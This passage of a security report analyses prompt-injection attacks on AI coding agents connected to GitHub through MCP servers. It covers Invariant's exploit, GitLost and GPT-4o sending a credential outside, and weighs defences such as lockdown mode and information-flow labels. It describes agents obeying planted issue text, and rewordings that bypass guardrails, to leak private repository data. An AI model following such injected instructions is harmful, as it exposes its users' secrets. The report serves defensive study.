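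The scanner's accuracy in practice remains unclear. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested MCP-scan on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, and it flagged only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. This is a poor result for anyone who relies on the tool to vet servers, but many of the other attacks were in launch commands or program code, which MCP-scan largely did not examine, and the experiment did not test toxic flows between benign tools. The paper also notes that MCP-scan has to start a server to read its descriptions, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished. Agent Scan now asks for permission before starting a server, and Snyk recommends running it in a sandbox when the servers are untrusted.

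The other evidence concerns agent skills, which Agent Scan also checks. These are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found that the share marked as suspicious ranged from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on another. When they compared 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects they came from, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Most of the flags were probably false alarms, though some of the cleared skills may be dangerous, because a careful attacker could write a project that matches a malicious skill.

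Snyk's own figures look much better. According to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), Snyk reports catching 90% to 100% of malicious skills with no false alarms on 100 harmless ones. But if those 100 were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean around 7,000 false alarms in a collection the size of Holzbauer's. The paper, which presents a competing scanner, did not test Snyk's directly, citing licensing and reproducibility concerns.

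There seems to be no independent test of the toxic-flow warnings. Snyk's terms make such a test harder, because the company treats large-scale scanning through its standard interface as abuse and blocks the accounts responsible. In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks gave the technique its cautious "Assess" rating in *Toxic flow analysis for AI*, which seems about right given this evidence.

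### One repository per session

Finding a possible flow doesn't stop it. To stop the GitHub attack, Invariant proposed a Guardrails rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Guardrails compares the owner and repository name in each relevant call with those in earlier calls, and blocks any call that names a different repository.

In the demonstration, the agent first listed the issues in the Pacman repository. The rule would then have blocked it from reading a file in a private repository, so the salary and the relocation plan would have stayed private. Because the rule doesn't depend on recognising the planted text, an attacker cannot get around it by rewording the issue.

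The names of the private projects might still have leaked. A call that lists all of a user's repositories doesn't name a specific one, so Invariant's rule, as printed, would apparently allow it. The agent could then put the names in a pull request to the Pacman repository, the one repository it was allowed to use.

Other attacks could also stay within a single repository. A planted issue might make the agent copy a file from the user's computer into a public pull request, or delete something in the repository it is working in. Data from a private repository could also leave through another server's email tool, because the rule covers only GitHub calls. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may bring private data from an earlier session into one where it reads a malicious issue.

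The rule also blocks legitimate work. Programmers often change a shared library and then update the projects that use it, or move a bug report from a public repository to a private one. Even comparing two public repositories would break the rule, although neither contains anything secret. Invariant wrote that its approach keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries exclude work that spans repositories. Unlike a token limited to one repository, the rule lets the user choose a different repository in the next session without changing the token.

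### SAMOS and control of information flow

Ntousakis's thesis proposes SAMOS, a system with a less blunt restriction. It uses information flow control, a long-established approach in which labels determine where information may go. All calls between the client and the MCP servers pass through a gateway. Each tool has two labels, both either high or low, for the confidentiality of what it reads and of the places it writes to. The gateway also keeps a label for the session and updates it after every call.

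In the GitHub case, the agent reads a public issue and the gateway marks the session as low. If the agent then tries to read a private repository, the gateway blocks the call. A classic confidentiality rule would let the agent read the private file and then refuse the public pull request. Blocking the read is safer because the private data never reaches a model that has just read a stranger's text. But it also blocks users who have a good reason to look at a private file after a public issue. Ntousakis suggests that future versions could handle mixed work with separate agents in separate sessions.

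Unlike Invariant's rule, SAMOS could let an agent work across several public repositories, or several private ones. It could also stop the agent from listing private project names if someone had labelled the listing tool correctly. But GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so no fixed label suits it. Ntousakis considers having the tool report each repository's confidentiality, which would require changing the tool. Ntousakis also considers splitting it into a public and a private version, but the outcome would then depend on the agent choosing the right one.

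The thesis reports that SAMOS blocks the GitHub attack while preserving the server's original functionality. The evidence is a single case study, with no measurements of how many attacks SAMOS stops or how many ordinary tasks it disrupts. Developers or administrators must label every tool by hand. The design also assumes tools behave honestly, so it does not cover malicious servers.

The second WhatsApp attack would be harder for SAMOS to stop. Chats are clearly confidential, but the tool that sends messages can reach both a trusted friend and an attacker. If its write label is low, the gateway has to stop the agent from sending anything after it has read a chat, which makes the assistant much less useful. If the label is high, the gateway lets the stolen contacts through. Labelling individual pieces of data could help, because a system could then check whether the recipient's number came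 from the user or from an incoming message. Two earlier designs, CaMeL and FIDES, label data this way. Ntousakis chose to label whole tools because labelling data so finely is difficult at scale.

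## GitHub's response and whether it stops the attack

Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server but wrote that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. Critics answered that the user had caused the problem by giving the agent an access token that was too broad.

### The dispute over the token

Commenters debated the exploit on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where Beurer-Kellner answered for Invariant Labs. Critics pointed out that users can limit GitHub's fine-grained tokens to a single repository. One commenter said that most vulnerability reports at their workplace amounted to saying that an attacker who takes over a program can do whatever the user authorised it to do. Another replied that the person who grants the access is not the person who exploits it.

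A narrow token stops this attack, as the critics said, and Invariant recommended one itself. Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but replied that people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. Narrow tokens are also a nuisance to set up. One commenter imagined a user looking at GitHub's 20 to 30 permissions, giving up, and creating a token that covers everything and never expires. Another commenter said they had done this.

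GitHub advertises work that needs broader access. In June 2026 it opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents automatically when something happens in a repository. The announcement quotes an executive at the car retailer Carvana praising the product for changes that span multiple repositories (GitHub, 2026). GitHub can't easily sell agents for such work and also treat a token that covers several repositories as simply the user's mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep separate tokens for different projects, as GitHub (2026) advises in the MCP server's README of 17 June 2026. This would have prevented the leak, but it doesn't help with a task that involves both a public and a private repository.

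DevClass reported the finding in 2025 without comment from GitHub. GitHub's later announcements of new protections discuss prompt injection but don't mention Invariant. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, came closer to a public reply. About a year after the disclosure, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* described the attack, attributed it to unnamed researchers, and proposed a defence that Microsoft and GitHub had built together.

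### Secret scanning and sanitisation

In August 2025 GitHub added secret scanning to the hosted version of its MCP server. The server inspects tool calls involving public repositories and blocks any that contain a credential, such as a password or an access key. The protection is on by default. According to GitHub's current documentation, it also applies to private repositories covered by GitHub Advanced Security.

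Secret scanning would not have stopped the original attack, because the agent leaked personal facts and project names, not credentials. GitHub warned at launch that the feature does not stop leaks of other data. It is still worth having, because programmers sometimes leave keys in private repositories, and a stolen key can do more damage than a leaked salary.

In December 2025 GitHub introduced sanitisation, also on by default. The server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in code blocks from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. Milanta's issue was written in ordinary, visible English, so sanitisation would not have removed it.

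Sanitisation mainly helps when a person reads an issue before passing it to an agent, because the agent then receives roughly the text that the person saw. In Invariant's demonstration, the user had not read the issues before asking the agent to look at them.

### Lockdown mode

GitHub's December release also included lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories if its author lacks push access (the right to change a repository's files directly). Somebody had proposed such a filter to the server's developers soon after the disclosure. DevClass thought the idea was interesting but crude, because it would probably hide many useful contributions.

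Lockdown mode addresses how the attack began. Milanta's issue represented one that a stranger might post, and an agent that never receives strangers' issues can't follow instructions in them. But the user has to switch lockdown mode on, and GitHub's documentation leaves some doubt about whether it covers the tool that delivered the malicious issue to the agent.

The June 2026 README lists the affected tools. When an agent requests a single issue or pull request written by an outsider, the server returns an error. When it requests comments, reviews or sub-issues, the server removes any written by outsiders. The README's list does not include the tools for listing and searching a repository's issues. In the demonstration, the malicious text reached the model through the listing tool.

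The README's list may be incomplete. GitHub's lockdown page for Agentic Workflows describes the mode more broadly, as a filter on issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. A user who depends on lockdown mode should test it by having an outsider post a harmless issue and then asking the agent to list the repository's issues.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a test of the mode, but only for reading single issues. The server blocked an issue by an outsider. It also blocked one whose author presumably had push access, because the tester's token did not let the server check that author's permissions. Classmethod concluded that the mode suits people protecting repositories they collaborate on, not people reading other projects. This limitation would not have mattered in Invariant's demonstration, where the user owned the repository.

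Lockdown mode also had flaws of its own:

- A bug report by dsyme describes a failure with the kinds of token that automated workflows and GitHub apps use. The server received an empty list of collaborators and therefore blocked all content in public repositories, including content from trusted people.
- In April 2026 kerobbi (2026), in *Fix lockdown mode permission check*, proposed a different way of looking up an author's rights. The security company Aikido (2026) lists what is apparently the same change, released in version 1.0.3, as the fix for a high-risk flaw that could let attackers get past the filter.
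- An entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) concerns servers that several people share over the web. The server ran every later user's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

Aikido's reading of the April change is doubtful. According to kerobbi, the old check already blocked content whenever it failed, and the new one kept that behaviour. Aikido gives no example of a successful bypass. The failures that dsyme and Classmethod observed made lockdown mode too strict, which is inconvenient but safer than being too lenient. However, users who lose legitimate content may turn lockdown mode off.

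Even when lockdown mode works perfectly, it hides bug reports from people without push access, and most public projects depend on those reports. GitHub's lockdown page says a project can reasonably disable the mode for jobs such as issue triage, planning and spam detection, provided the workflow has other safety controls. In Invariant's demonstration, the user asked an agent to look at a public project's open issues. That is close to issue triage, so lockdown mode is least practical for the kind of task Invariant attacked.

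### Labels that follow the data

The defence that Microsoft and GitHub built together uses information flow control, the approach behind Ntousakis's SAMOS. GitHub's server can attach two labels to each result it returns. One marks the data as public or private, the other as trusted or untrusted. The client combines the labels of everything the agent has read and checks them before each new call. In the original attack, this would work roughly as follows:

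1. The agent lists the Pacman repository's issues. Its context is now public and untrusted.
2. The agent looks up the user's other repositories. Some are private, so its context becomes private and untrusted.
3. The agent reads the private README files, which leaves the labels unchanged.
4. The agent tries to open a pull request in the public repository. The policy forbids an agent with private data and untrusted text in its context from posting publicly, so the client blocks the call or asks the user.

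GitHub's server labels each result by the repository it came from, which avoids SAMOS's problem with tools that read both public and private files. The labels may also protect the names of private projects, which Invariant's one-repository rule apparently did not. According to GitHub's documentation for the labelling code, *ifc* (2026), a repository search that returns even one private repository gets the private label.

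This is the most convincing of GitHub's answers to the original attack, because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text or hiding every outsider's report. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can run uninterrupted. An agent that has read both a public issue and a private file would need approval even for a harmless public comment, so some of the old confirmation problem remains.

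Few users are likely to have this protection, however. They have to request the labels in the server's configuration, and the labels block nothing unless the client enforces them. Microsoft describes support for the labels in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, as experimental. Users must also switch that support on, and it covers only selected tools of GitHub's server and no other MCP servers. Someone using Claude Desktop, as in the demonstration, would need that application or another program to enforce the labels.

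### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 the security company Noma Security disclosed a similar leak in Agentic Workflows and named it GitLost. In this product, a team writes an agent's instructions in a text file, and GitHub runs the agent unattended when a chosen event occurs. In *GitLost*, Levi tested a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue, and it could also read other repositories in the same organisation and reply with a comment.

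The attack used an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The issue included a question about the README of a private repository. The agent fetched that file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small rewording of the request bypassed them.

The attacker needed no access to the organisation, but the workflow did not start until the issue was assigned. Levi says a GitHub automation assigned it, while mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers did. An organisation that assigns new issues automatically would be more exposed than one where a maintainer reads them first.

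mcp.directory also examined the workflow's published configuration. The agent read the repositories through GitHub's own MCP server, which ran in read-only mode. That mode removes the tools for changing anything on GitHub, and it would have prevented the pull request in Invariant's attack. In GitLost it didn't help, because a second MCP server handled the agent's comments. The configuration allowed the agent one comment and did not restrict what the comment contained, though a separate job was supposed to scan it for threats. A private data tool on one server and a public sink on another were enough for a toxic flow.

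Commenters on the researchers' test issue repeated the objection to Invariant's demonstration, pointing out that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. The researchers had supplied a separate token that could read the private one, although GitHub's documentation advises limiting access to the repositories a workflow needs. mcp.directory agrees but argues that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that the important question is how many organisations have a similar setup. It suspects that some do but has no figures. GitLost is therefore good evidence that GitHub's guardrails can fail when a token is too broad, but it provides little evidence of how many private repositories are at risk.

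GitHub knew about the weakness in general terms. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, which was online by June 2026, describes a filter that ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. A workflow can ignore everything below a chosen rank. This is more flexible than lockdown mode because a maintainer can let the agent read a stranger's bug report by approving it with a label or an emoji reaction. But GitHub Next wrote that the filter cannot prevent leaks between repositories. Agentic Workflows tracked where private data went but did not yet stop it from reaching the wrong place.

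### What GitHub did after GitLost

Noma told GitHub about the problem and later published it with the company's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing credentials between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had neither added the note nor changed the code, and had not answered questions from The Register.

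GitHub apparently changed the documentation soon afterwards. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* and Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) both mention an update. Callahan says the update describes the vulnerable configuration but does not quote the new text, and found no security advisory or public statement from GitHub.

GitHub released Agentic Workflows for general use on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the release added enclaves, isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Noma had demonstrated this kind of leak, but Rojas does not connect the enclaves with GitLost or cite a test of them. Agents still get read-only permissions by default, and a team can require a person to approve an agent's proposed changes before a separate job carries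 them out.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover workflows that a team gives direct write permission, or jobs that a team adds itself. A team's safety therefore still depends on how it configures each workflow, much as it depended on the choice of token in 2025.

### How much better models help

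Invariant argued that aligning the model is not enough, since Claude 4 Opus had followed the instructions in Milanta's issue despite its safety training. GitHub's own 2025 research, *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, supports this. A researcher planted instructions in GitHub issues and then asked the Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, about those issues. In one test, GPT-4o read a GitHub credential from the user's computer and sent it to an outside website, without any request for confirmation.

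The models often ignored the planted instructions at first, and the researcher had to find wording that worked. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the researcher could still trick it reliably. In response, VS Code's developers changed the editor to ask the user before its agent opens an unfamiliar web address, whichever model the user has chosen.

Those models are old now, and some newer ones resist much better. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time. That rate may not hold for GitHub issues that an attacker keeps rewriting. In GitLost, the configuration listed Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, and a small rewording was enough for the attack to succeed.

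Attacks take little effort, so even a rate of 0.4% leaves some risk. If that rate did apply to issues, an attacker who posted one malicious issue in each of 1,000 projects with exposed agents could expect about four leaks. A single user with little to hide may find that risk acceptable. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything its user could ask of it. On that assumption, the user should choose a token as if the model would never resist an attack. A token without access to private repositories would prevent the remaining four leaks too.
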